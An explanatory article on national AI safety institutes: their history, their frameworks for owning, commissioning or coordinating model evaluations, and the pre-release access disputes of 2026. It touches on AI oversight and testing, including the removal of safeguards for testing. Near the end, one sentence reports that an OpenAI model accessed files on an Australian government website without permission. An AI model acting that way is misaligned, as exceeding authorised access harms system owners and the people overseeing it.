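# What a national AI safety institute must do itself and what it can only coordinate

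## What national AI safety institutes are and what work they do

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom set up the first one in November 2023, and by July 2026 nine countries and the European Union belonged to an international network of such bodies. Some of them do not have "safety" in their names. Their main work is evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Most of that effort goes into frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

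Money and people who know how to test AI models are both scarce, so a government must decide which tasks its institute has to do itself and which it can leave to other agencies, private firms or institutes abroad. The US institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An institute that tries to do everything spreads a small staff over work that others may already do well, but if it relies on others, it can lose a function when they pull out.

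### From a British taskforce to an international network

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces these institutes to April 2023, when the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on the most advanced AI. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In a joint declaration, the governments at the summit said that particular risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, partly because nobody fully understood what the most capable models could do, and they named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. The basic case for an institute is that somebody has to test models whose abilities nobody can predict.

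The United States announced its own institute in the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Japan followed in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). In December 2025 the Network also dropped "Safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator, as the UK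 government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The US body changed its name again in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September, President Trump had signed a directive telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Most documents from 2025 and 2026 use the earlier name, so "US CAISI" is still the convenient label.

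Under its new name, Britain's AI Security Institute still lists research on safeguards, on alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend) and on control, alongside its tests of national security risks. The American institute changed more. A NIST (2026) presentation from March gives five focus areas for US CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only supporting secure deployment comes close to the institute's purpose in 2023. But the centre's formal task list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, still includes evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, so the technical work continues without its original justification.

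### The 2024 description and where it no longer fits

In October 2024, when seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or something like one, Araujo and colleagues treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with common features. All three were technical government bodies without regulatory powers, and their mandate was the safety of advanced AI, not AI policy in general.

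The institutes' work fell into three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Evaluation was part of all three. For example, researchers develop a test of a model's ability to help with a cyber-attack, and standards work turns a good test into a protocol that others can repeat. Cooperation becomes easier once governments describe their findings in the same way.

Araujo and colleagues also suggest reasons for this design. Government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since companies that refused might later be compelled to grant it. It may also have helped them get sensitive information from other agencies. Without regulatory powers, the institutes avoided much procedure and political conflict, which helped them stay small and hire specialists. Araujo and colleagues rightly hedge most of these points, because nobody had yet compared institutes with and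 without these features. They also report critics' complaints that the institutes were too specialised, duplicated the work of standards bodies, and might be less impartial because of their closeness to industry.

Even in 2024 the three bodies did unequal shares of the work. Only the British institute had published substantial evaluations, while the American one had detailed plans. Japan's institute had said it would do no research and development and would use tests from its partners abroad. Araujo and colleagues called the first two "upstream" and Japan "downstream", and thought the EU and Canada might become downstream too. Relying on other countries' tests was therefore part of the model from the beginning, for reasons of money, talent and access to companies.

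Two years later, parts of the description are out of date. US CAISI's mandate has changed, as the March 2026 focus areas show, and the centre is now closer to politics. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent head. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report from the news site The Information, in which a White House official said the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre and blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Both accounts rest on unnamed officials, but both suggest that the White House is becoming more involved in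 the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the President could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. However, NIST's website carries US CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and NIST has more recently announced guidance from the renamed centre on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. It has become harder for people outside government to follow how American models perform in the centre's tests.

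The US, at least, has also changed what it means by cooperation. US CAISI's tasks include representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In a notice about the Network, NIST (2026) promised both to advocate for US interests and to support international approaches that reflect good measurement science. It can do both when institutes discuss how to score a test, but this is harder when a shared finding would justify restricting an American product.

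### The Network's members in late 2026

The AI Security Institute (2026) listed ten members in July 2026, after a meeting in Seoul. Germany and Italy took part in the 2024 agreement but are not listed in their own right. However, Germany and the UK issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety and security in June 2026.

| Member | Body | Parent department or host | Legal powers over developers |
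|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None known |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None known |
| European Union | EU AI Office | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| France | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | None known |
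| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None |
| Kenya | No details announced | No details announced | None known |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None known |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University, with the Infocomm Media Development Authority | None known |
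| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Cabinet Office | None; developers give access by agreement |
| United States | CAISSI, formerly US CAISI | NIST, Department of Commerce | None; voluntary agreements |

In 2024 Araujo and colleagues found that only the EU AI Office had an explicit link to a regulatory process. They wrote before the Australian and Korean institutes existed and had little information on Canada and Singapore, so their finding doesn't rule out such links elsewhere. The EU AI Office is also a different kind of member because it is a regulator, with power to fine companies, that also does an institute's technical work.

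Official websites disagree about which department the UK's AI Security Institute belongs to. In October 2026 the institute's own site still described it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the government had announced in July that it would distribute that department's functions among other ministries, and according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office. The institute's page on the central government website now lists the Cabinet Office as its parent. Some accounts instead name the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, an easy mistake because that office houses core Cabinet Office functions and has its own AI Taskforce, which is separate from the institute and unrelated to the 2023 taskforce.

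### Policy, capability and testing

An institute's name and parent organization reveal little about its staff's daily work. Official descriptions tend not to distinguish between three kinds of work that need different resources.

Policy development means deciding what the government should require, permit or fund. Australia largely separates this work from its AI safety institute. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page, the government created that office in July 2026 to coordinate across agencies and to design and legislate a national AI standard, including mandatory energy and water requirements for large data centres. The Australian AI Safety Institute is in a different department. It can supply evidence for such a standard without drafting the law or negotiating it with other ministries.

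Technical capability building means acquiring the people, software and methods needed for testing. For example, UK AISI released Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, as free open-source software in 2024. In June 2026 it followed this with an Engineering Playbook, which makes more of its research software public. Institutes in other countries can adopt a tool once it is published, but they still need engineers who can operate it and judge the results.

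Operational evaluation tests particular models to produce findings that somebody can act on. UK AISI recently compared the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, whose weights developers keep private. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

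That result matters for policy because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It also shows how quickly a finding goes out of date. A minister who relied on the 2025 figure would have overestimated how long the government has to prepare before frontier capabilities become freely available. A tool may serve for years, but an evaluation has to be repeated as new models arrive. A government that builds up capability but does not arrange regular testing will soon be giving advice based on old evidence.

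### Owning, commissioning and coordinating

The same British cyber comparison illustrates three ways of getting a task done. A government *owns* a task when it does the work with its own staff, facilities and authority, so that no outsider can stop it by withdrawing. UK AISI can own the open-weight half of the comparison because its engineers can download GLM-5.2, run it on computers the institute controls and publish the score, and Z.ai cannot stop them. For the closed half, the institute needs the developer to let it use the model, even if it wrote every test question itself.

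A government *commissions* a task when it pays or appoints an outside body to do it but stays responsible for the result. In this case it might hire a security company to run the cyber tests, but the government would set the terms, check the method and answer for the figures. To *coordinate* is to align other bodies' work by agreement, without the power to command it. UK AISI might ask the Japanese and Canadian institutes to run the same tests and compare scores, and either could decline or stop halfway.

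These are this reference's working definitions, and official documents use the words more loosely. US CAISI's task, for example, is to lead unclassified evaluations and to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and further assessments. Leading an evaluation does not always mean owning it, because the centre reaches developers through voluntary agreements, and a developer can veto any test that depends on one.

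Some arrangements fall between the categories. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute invited outside researchers to apply for grants of up to £200,000. A grant is like a commission in that public money directs the work towards a public purpose, but researchers on a grant are normally responsible for their own conclusions. Outside evaluators may also work for the developer instead of the government. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers, have promoted the use of independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit those firms' access or do without them. When the developer is the client, the government has no contract to enforce and may not see the full result.

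Coordination can also be hard to assess from outside. NIST founded an AI Safety Consortium in 2024 to gather views on measurement from companies, universities and other organisations, and it grew from about 200 members to about 280. NIST renamed and refocused the group in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had shared no records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The consortium may have done useful work in private, but its membership count doesn't show whether anyone ran a test, agreed a method or changed a decision as a result.

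## How to decide whether a government must do a task itself

Governments have no agreed rule for deciding whether to own a task, commission it or coordinate it. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an Oxford workshop whose participants thought institutes could evaluate models, develop standards or coordinate third parties. Four existing tests can help a minister choose among those roles. Researchers designed one for AI audits, and the three older ones come from economics, US procurement rules and EU law. The tests conflict in places, and none quantifies what a government loses when a partner withdraws, so a simple calculation of that loss is a useful addition.

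### Dividing an audit into steps

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. Eight are American, and the ninth is the EU's supervision of large online platforms. The paper uses "audit" broadly, to include exploratory evaluations and continuous monitoring.

Any audit can be divided into three steps: developing the method and rules, collecting evidence, and judging that evidence. For a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions for measuring a model, the first step means choosing or writing questions that match the risk and packaging them as software. An engineer then collects evidence by running the model through the questions, which can take a lot of work if the formats don't match. Judging the evidence means reading the scores, deciding whether to run more tests or ask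 for corrections, and writing the report.

A government can give each step of a task to a different party. It might let companies help write the method, hire a firm to run it, and leave the verdict to its own officials. Stein and colleagues distinguish four kinds of auditor: public bodies, private auditors appointed by the government, private auditors chosen by the company being audited, and the company's own staff. Public bodies have legal mandates and security clearances but cannot expand quickly. A company's own staff know the product best but are the least independent. An auditor chosen by the company can grow with demand, but has a reason to be lenient if it wants repeat business.

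### Criticality and efficiency

The choice among these auditors begins with what Stein and colleagues call criticality. It has four parts, and they needed a rough measure of each to compare industries as different as aviation and accounting:

- **Harm to others** is the damage that people outside the company would suffer if something went wrong. The measure is the likelihood and impact of a related event in the UK's National Risk Register.
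- **Risk uncertainty** is how poorly experts understand the risk. The measure combines the number of pages of international technical standards with the share of standards still in draft.
- **Verification cost** is how hard it is to check a company's claims. The measure is how invasive the tests are, from a desk review up to experiments in real conditions.
- **Information sensitivity** is the harm that could follow if audit information leaked. The measure is the strictest official classification that applies to it.

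If criticality is high, the auditor has to be independent, which means a public body or someone the government appoints. If it is low, efficiency matters more, and the choice depends on who already has, or can build, the capacity (staff and money), competence and access to information. The volume of work also matters, because a public body that could inspect six companies may be unable to inspect six hundred. The last step is to assign the audit to the auditor whose strengths fit it.

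The table gives the ratings for all nine regimes.

| Regime | Harm to others | Risk uncertainty | Verification cost | Information sensitivity | Audit steps the government takes part in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | High | Medium | Medium | High | All three |
| Civil aircraft | Medium | Medium | High | High | All three |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | All three |
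| Online platforms (EU) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | All three |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | Medium | Low | Low | High | Two |
| Power grid cybersecurity | High | Low | Low | High | Developing only |
| Radio-frequency devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | Developing only |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Developing only |
| Financial securities | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Developing only |

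Aviation and telecoms show most clearly how much the government's share of the work can differ. To certify an aircraft, auditors have to inspect it on site and test it in real conditions, and the Federal Aviation Administration is heavily involved from start to finish. Even so, it delegates some work to outside individuals and organisations, and some of its staff oversee them. For radio-frequency devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, while the government helps to set the rules and checks the private auditors. There are too many kinds of device for officials to test each one, and a faulty device does relatively little harm.

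Stein and colleagues also suggest that the information involved in telecoms audits is less sensitive. But in their appendix they rate radio devices and aircraft equally high on sensitivity, because export controls apply to both. Sensitivity therefore can't explain why the two regimes differ.

The power grid is another awkward case because it has the same high ratings for harm and sensitivity as nuclear cybersecurity, yet the government leaves others to gather the evidence. Grid security, however, has lower uncertainty and is cheaper to verify. For online platforms, none of the four ratings is high, yet the European Commission takes part in every step. One likely reason is that the Commission supervises only a handful of very large companies. Stein and colleagues treat market concentration as a separate factor and find that governments tend to do more of the auditing when a few firms dominate,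 as they do in frontier AI.

It is much less certain where AI belongs. Stein and colleagues counted low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and averaged the four factors with three others: market concentration, public attention and how specialised the auditors' skills are. The averages for the nine regimes run from 1.43 for radio devices and company accounts to 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. Advanced AI gets a range of 1.7 to 2.86, which covers most of that scale. A government therefore has to decide how dangerous it thinks the technology is before it can learn much from the framework about AI as a whole. The framework is more useful for comparing one AI audit with another.

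For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing for critical risks such as threats to national security, especially when the tester needs sensitive information or has full ("white-box") or partial ("grey-box") access to the model's inner workings. They think a private market under public oversight could handle most audits of a developer's governance and security, along with simpler "black-box" tests, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. If AI turns out to be as critical as nuclear power or aviation, they expect a large jurisdiction to need hundreds of public auditing staff.

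An important limit of this advice is that Stein and colleagues observed who audits in each industry but, as they acknowledge, did not measure whether the audits work. They assume that a regime works well when the auditor's strengths match the conditions of the industry. But they also acknowledge that politics and history shape these regimes, and an arrangement can last for decades because nobody has had a reason to change it. Some of the measures are also crude. For example, medical software is rated high for harm because of the risk of an accident with dangerous goods. The nine cases are better evidence of which factors to consider than of how much weight to give each one.

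### Tests from economics, procurement and EU law

Transaction-cost economists compare ways of organising work by the cost of making and policing the agreement as well as the cost of the work itself. A contract is a good choice if the buyer can describe the service exactly, check it cheaply and switch suppliers, but a bad one if the buyer cannot foresee what it will need or has invested in something that would be useless without that supplier. For example, an institute that had built all its test software around one contractor's secure laboratory would be in a weak bargaining position when the contract came up for renewal.

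In *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999), Oliver Williamson applied this reasoning to government departments. He asked why public bureaucracy is so common when people believe it is inefficient, and argued that it suits some transactions and not others. His main example was "sovereign" work such as foreign affairs, where the state needs probity, meaning loyalty and honesty in carrying out the task, more than it needs a low price.

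In *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, Dagdeviren and Robertson (2015) object that Williamson treats public provision as a last resort, and that his framework, built mostly around sovereign administration, does not suit services such as water and sanitation. This objection has some force for AI testing, because a secret weapons test resembles defence work but a routine benchmark does not. *Governance as integrity* (2019), a case study of internal oversight at the United Nations, considers independence alongside probity. AI testing needs auditors with both, because even an honest auditor may be reluctant to criticise the organisation that pays it.

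Some arrangements fall between doing a task inside a government department and contracting it out. Stein and colleagues adapted their framework from the economist Claude Ménard's 2004 work on hybrid organisations, in which partners remain separate but share some resources and decisions. If several institutes maintained one test together, each with its own staff and budget, that would be a hybrid. Ménard's factors are uncertainty, transaction costs and how specialised the necessary assets are. For auditing, Stein and colleagues interpret the last factor as how far an auditor's skills carry over to other work.

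US agencies must follow the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), which allows only federal employees to perform "inherently governmental" functions. It defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that the government must perform them itself. The office took this definition from an existing statute and added two tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014). A function qualifies by its nature if it involves exercising sovereign power, such as arresting somebody or representing the country in an intergovernmental body. It also qualifies if whoever performs it commits the government to one of several courses of action, unless existing policy narrows the choice and officials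 oversee the decision.

Contractors may still gather information, recommend actions and choose their own techniques, but they must not do so much of the work that officials have no real decision left to make. An agency breaks the rule if a contractor gives it a finished conclusion that nobody at the agency is able to question, even if an official signs it.

The office also recognises "critical" functions, which an agency needs to carry out and keep control of its mission. Contractors may do this work, but the agency must employ enough people expert enough to manage them and to keep critical operations going if a contractor defaults. When the office consulted on the rule, about 30,000 people sent a form letter asking it to reserve critical functions for federal employees as well, and about 240 sent a different one warning that the policy would discourage agencies from using the private sector.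 The office kept the two categories separate. The rule is still in force. The government revised its acquisition-planning regulations in August 2025, according to the law firm Schwabe's *FAR Council Issues Revisions to Parts 7, 24 and 44*, and OPM, the federal personnel office, lists the 2011 letter among the requirements that the new text retains.

Subsidiarity is a test of which level of government should act. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act outside its areas of exclusive power only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. The rule binds only the EU, but any government can use the same reasoning to decide whether to leave a task to an international body.

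### Where the tests conflict

Stein and colleagues consider how critical a task is before they consider efficiency. Williamson compares organisational costs first and, on Dagdeviren and Robertson's reading, turns to the state only when everything else fails. The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions about a task that is dangerous but easy to write into a contract.

The US rule and Stein and colleagues also differ somewhat on who should collect evidence. Under the US rule, an agency could hire a contractor to run even a critical test, because gathering information is not normally an inherently governmental function. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in such tests, but they also accept auditors whom the government appoints, which narrows the difference. Neither approach would leave a dangerous-capability test entirely to a firm that the developer selects and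 pays.

Subsidiarity and secrecy are harder to reconcile. A pandemic crosses borders, so the scale of the harm favors international testing. But governments often won't share the intelligence that would make the test realistic, which favors testing at home. Guidance also differs on staff shortages. Stein and colleagues consider a shortage of skilled staff when choosing an auditor, whereas the US rule requires an agency that lacks the staff for an inherently governmental function to hire them.

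The tests are easier to combine if each one does the job it is best at. One workable order is:

1. Split the task into developing, collecting and judging.
2. Reserve for officials any decision that commits the government to a course of action.
3. Rate the remaining steps for criticality. If it is high, use officials or auditors whom the government appoints.
4. Move a step to an international body only if that body would do it better and can get the necessary information.
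5. For everything else, compare the possible partners' staff, skills and access, and consider how hard it would be to write and enforce an agreement with them.
6. Estimate what would happen if the chosen partner withdrew.

### Putting a figure on dependence

The final step needs some arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance of losing a partner in a given year, and *D* the damage from that loss, including delays, the search for a replacement and any decisions that ministers make without evidence in the meantime. *E* is the extra yearly cost of doing the work in-house. Owning the task pays when:

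*p* × *D* > *E*

Here is an example with invented numbers. A security firm runs an institute's cyber tests for £1 million a year. An in-house team would cost £2.2 million, so *E* is £1.2 million. If the firm left, the institute would lose most of a year's results, and officials value that damage at £8 million. The expected loss equals *E* when the chance of losing the firm is 15% a year. At 10%, the expected loss is £0.8 million, so the institute should keep the contract. At 20%, it is £1.6 million, so the institute should build its own team.

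A smaller team may be better than either choice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the institute spends £0.3 million a year on two engineers who can run the firm's tests and brief a replacement, and that this cuts the damage from £8 million to £3 million. At a 20% risk, the engineers and the remaining expected loss together cost £0.9 million, compared with a £1.6 million expected loss from relying on the firm alone and £1.2 million extra for full ownership. With these figures, the small team is the cheapest option for any risk between 6% and 30%. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy similarly tells agencies to consider the effect of a contractor's default and to keep enough expertise to carry on.

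The formula can understate the expected loss if partners are more likely to leave when losing them would do the most damage. Suppose that in four years out of five, the chance of losing the partner is 5% and the damage would be £2 million. In the fifth year, a crisis raises the chance to 40% and the damage to £30 million. An official who multiplied the average chance (12%) by the average damage (£7.6 million) would get an expected loss of about £0.9 million and keep the contract. The correct figure is about £2.5 million, more than twice the extra cost of ownership. This pattern is plausible in AI testing, because a damaging result gives both a developer and its home government a motive to stop cooperating.

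Officials will rarely know *p* or *D* with any confidence, but they can calculate how large the damage would have to be to justify doing the work in-house. If in-house work costs an extra £1.2 million and the risk is 5%, it is worth the extra money only if the damage would exceed £24 million. People who know the task can often judge whether that is realistic. An in-house team can also fail. A finance ministry can cut the team's budget, and the team can lose its leaders, as US CAISI did.

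### Three tasks put through the tests

The steps a government must do itself differ considerably among a biological-misuse evaluation, a multilingual safety benchmark and an audit of a developer's internal governance. The table shows a reasonable allocation for each step, though a government with unusual resources or laws might choose another.

| Task | Developing the method | Collecting evidence | Judging the result |
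|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-misuse evaluation using secret information | Own | Own, or commission cleared specialists | Own |
| Multilingual safety benchmark | Coordinate | Coordinate | Own |
| Audit of a developer's internal governance | Coordinate | Commission | Own |

The biological evaluation measures whether a model could help somebody make or release a dangerous pathogen. The test questions are themselves dangerous because they may include secret information about which steps attackers usually fail at. Criticality is high on all four counts: an attack could kill people who have never used the model, experts disagree about how much a model would help, testing takes skilled manual work, and the material is secret. The efficiency test changes little, because few private firms have biologists with the right clearances.

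The transaction-cost test also favours ownership. Nobody can write a contract in advance for everything testers might discover, and a secret question set can't be sold to anyone else. Under the US procurement rule, a cleared contractor could still run the test and report the results, but officials would have to decide whether the results amounted to a national security threat and what to do about it. They would need enough expertise to reject the contractor's interpretation.

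Subsidiarity gives a less clear answer. The danger crosses borders, but Article 4 of the same treaty leaves national security to the member states, and many small countries have no suitable laboratory. Countries could share an unclassified version of the test and leave the secret part to those that hold the information. The dependence test also favours government ownership, because an outside provider would be hard to replace and losing one could do very great damage. A country with a defence laboratory already has part of the capacity, so the extra cost is lower. In that case the government owns the task, but its AI institute may only coordinate it because the laboratory belongs to another department.

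The multilingual benchmark checks whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages, such as Swahili or Korean. Criticality is low because most of the questions can be fairly ordinary, and testers need only black-box access and a standard scoring method. The deciding factor is efficiency, which favors having each country write and check its own part. No institute employs fluent speakers of every language, and a translator working alone may miss the slang or local context that makes a request harmful.

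One of Ménard's hybrids suits this case well. The institutes keep their own staff but share a format and scoring rules, which are of little use to any of them alone. The US procurement rule doesn't prevent this, because writing and running test questions doesn't commit a government to anything. Subsidiarity supports agreeing on the common format internationally and doing the language work at home. Each government should still judge for itself what a poor score means for its citizens and whether to act on it.

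Partners will drop out from time to time. If ten institutes each had a 10% chance of leaving in a given year (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one would be about 65%. The damage would usually be small, because the benchmark would only go without updates in one language until someone else took it over. Full ownership would be a far greater burden on each government. Each member only needs to keep a complete copy of the questions, the code and the scoring instructions.

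**The governance audit** examines whether a developer follows its own safety procedures. Auditors check, for example, who can stop a release or whether managers act on warnings from staff, and they work mostly from documents and interviews. Stein and colleagues think private auditors under public oversight could do this work, because other industries have long experience of similar audits and the information would seldom endanger the public if it leaked. The efficiency test supports the same conclusion, since compliance auditors are easier to find than biologists with security clearances.

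The paper accepts auditors chosen by the company only where people understand the risks well and the procedure is standardised. Neither is clearly true of frontier AI, where nobody yet knows which internal procedures prevent accidents. The paper also cites research on how auditors who hope for repeat business go easy on the companies they audit, including an experiment with polluting firms in India. It would be safer for the government to appoint the auditor, if it has the legal power.

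A contract for this work is fairly easy to write, because the auditor can check the company's conduct against its own written procedures. Under the US rule, the auditor may gather evidence and recommend a conclusion, but an official has to decide on any penalty. Subsidiarity favours one audit for the whole EU, because the same board and procedures govern a model wherever the company sells it. Separate audits by the 27 member states would mostly repeat each other. The government depends only modestly on any one firm as long as several qualified firms compete. If only one or two firms understand AI developers, the government needs a few auditors of its own who could take over.

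The right division of work may also change over time. Stein and colleagues found that in fields such as healthcare and aviation, public bodies learned from continued access to information, wrote more standardised guidelines and could then leave more of the auditing to private firms. They warn that people with inside access don't always share what they learn, as when financial auditors withheld information in the Enron scandal. When a government commissions governance audits, the contract should therefore let its officials see the auditor's evidence as well as the final report.

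## Getting models to test before release

An institute cannot test a closed model before release without the developer's permission. This pre-release access gives the developer and the government time to act on what testers find. If testers find that a model can break into hospital computers, the developer can strengthen its safeguards or delay the launch, and the government can tell hospitals to fix their software. After the launch, the same finding may come too late, because attackers can already use the model.

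### What a developer hands over

In Britain and the United States, an institute that has an agreement with a developer can request access to its model. In the EU, a regulator with legal powers can also do so. The developer and the body making the request then settle which version of the model the testers will get, for how long, and on whose computers it will run.

The simplest arrangement is an application programming interface (API), which lets the testers' software send questions to a model on the developer's computers and receive answers. The developer keeps the model, can record every question, and can close the connection at any time.

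Testers also can't learn everything they want to know through an ordinary interface. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have complied. Testers therefore ask for a second version with its safeguards reduced or removed. They can then compare the two versions to judge the model's ability and the strength of its safeguards separately. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give US CAISI such versions.

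Testers may also get internal information, such as the results of the developer's own tests or a description of how the safeguards work, which helps them look for weaknesses the developer missed. The deepest access is a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An institute that held the weights on its own computers could keep testing that model even if the developer stopped cooperating, though it would have to ask again for the next model's weights.

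A developer worries that its model will leak, and a government doesn't want a company to record test questions drawn from secret intelligence. US CAISI's agreements deal with the government's concern by supporting tests in classified environments. Edwards says that in March 2026 the centre began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential.

### Access by agreement

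The US institute signed the first American agreements in August 2024, in separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for receiving "major new models" before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

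In May 2026 US CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. Edwards reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Voluntary access can therefore support a lot of testing, but the total doesn't show how many of the models were unreleased, how long the testers had, or whether a developer ever changed its plans because of a result.

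*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's arrangements are also voluntary and that only new legislation could change that. It also notes that the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. These findings help explain why companies cooperate, since they get expert testing from a government and can fix flaws before customers encounter them. But a developer that is free to refuse testing can also be pressured to refuse it, including by its own government.

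### The British interruption of September and October 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to vetted organisations. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix the flaws before attackers found them. UK AISI was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). In June the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, effectively barring foreign users from both.

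On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations had the model and that the company was working with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

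The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, soon raised the withheld model in Parliament with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who agreed that AI posed risks to national security, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. In passages quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, de Zoete said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had Mythos 5.1. He also said UK AISI was in daily contact with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

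De Zoete also argued that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). This is a fair answer for following AI's general progress, because leading models tend to gain similar abilities within months of each other. It is weaker for assessing Mythos 5.1 in particular, because a test of OpenAI's model can't show whether Anthropic's safeguards work.

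On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, the companies had to either withhold their models from one of the best-resourced government testers in the world or risk annoying the White House.

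A senior American official gave Politico two reasons, which were that the government wanted to ensure US systems were secure before its partners received the models, and that the developers were American companies. The security argument has some substance. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous to every system that still has them, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak. American agencies might reasonably want to repair their own systems first. The request also came the week Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission.

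However, security can justify a delay only until the repairs are finished, while the companies' nationality could justify one indefinitely. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reported in June that Washington was said to oppose sharing Mythos with any foreign government, to keep its lead in AI. The official also told Politico that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to judge from outside, because UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. The Americans may have already finished with Astra, or they may not have applied the policy every time.

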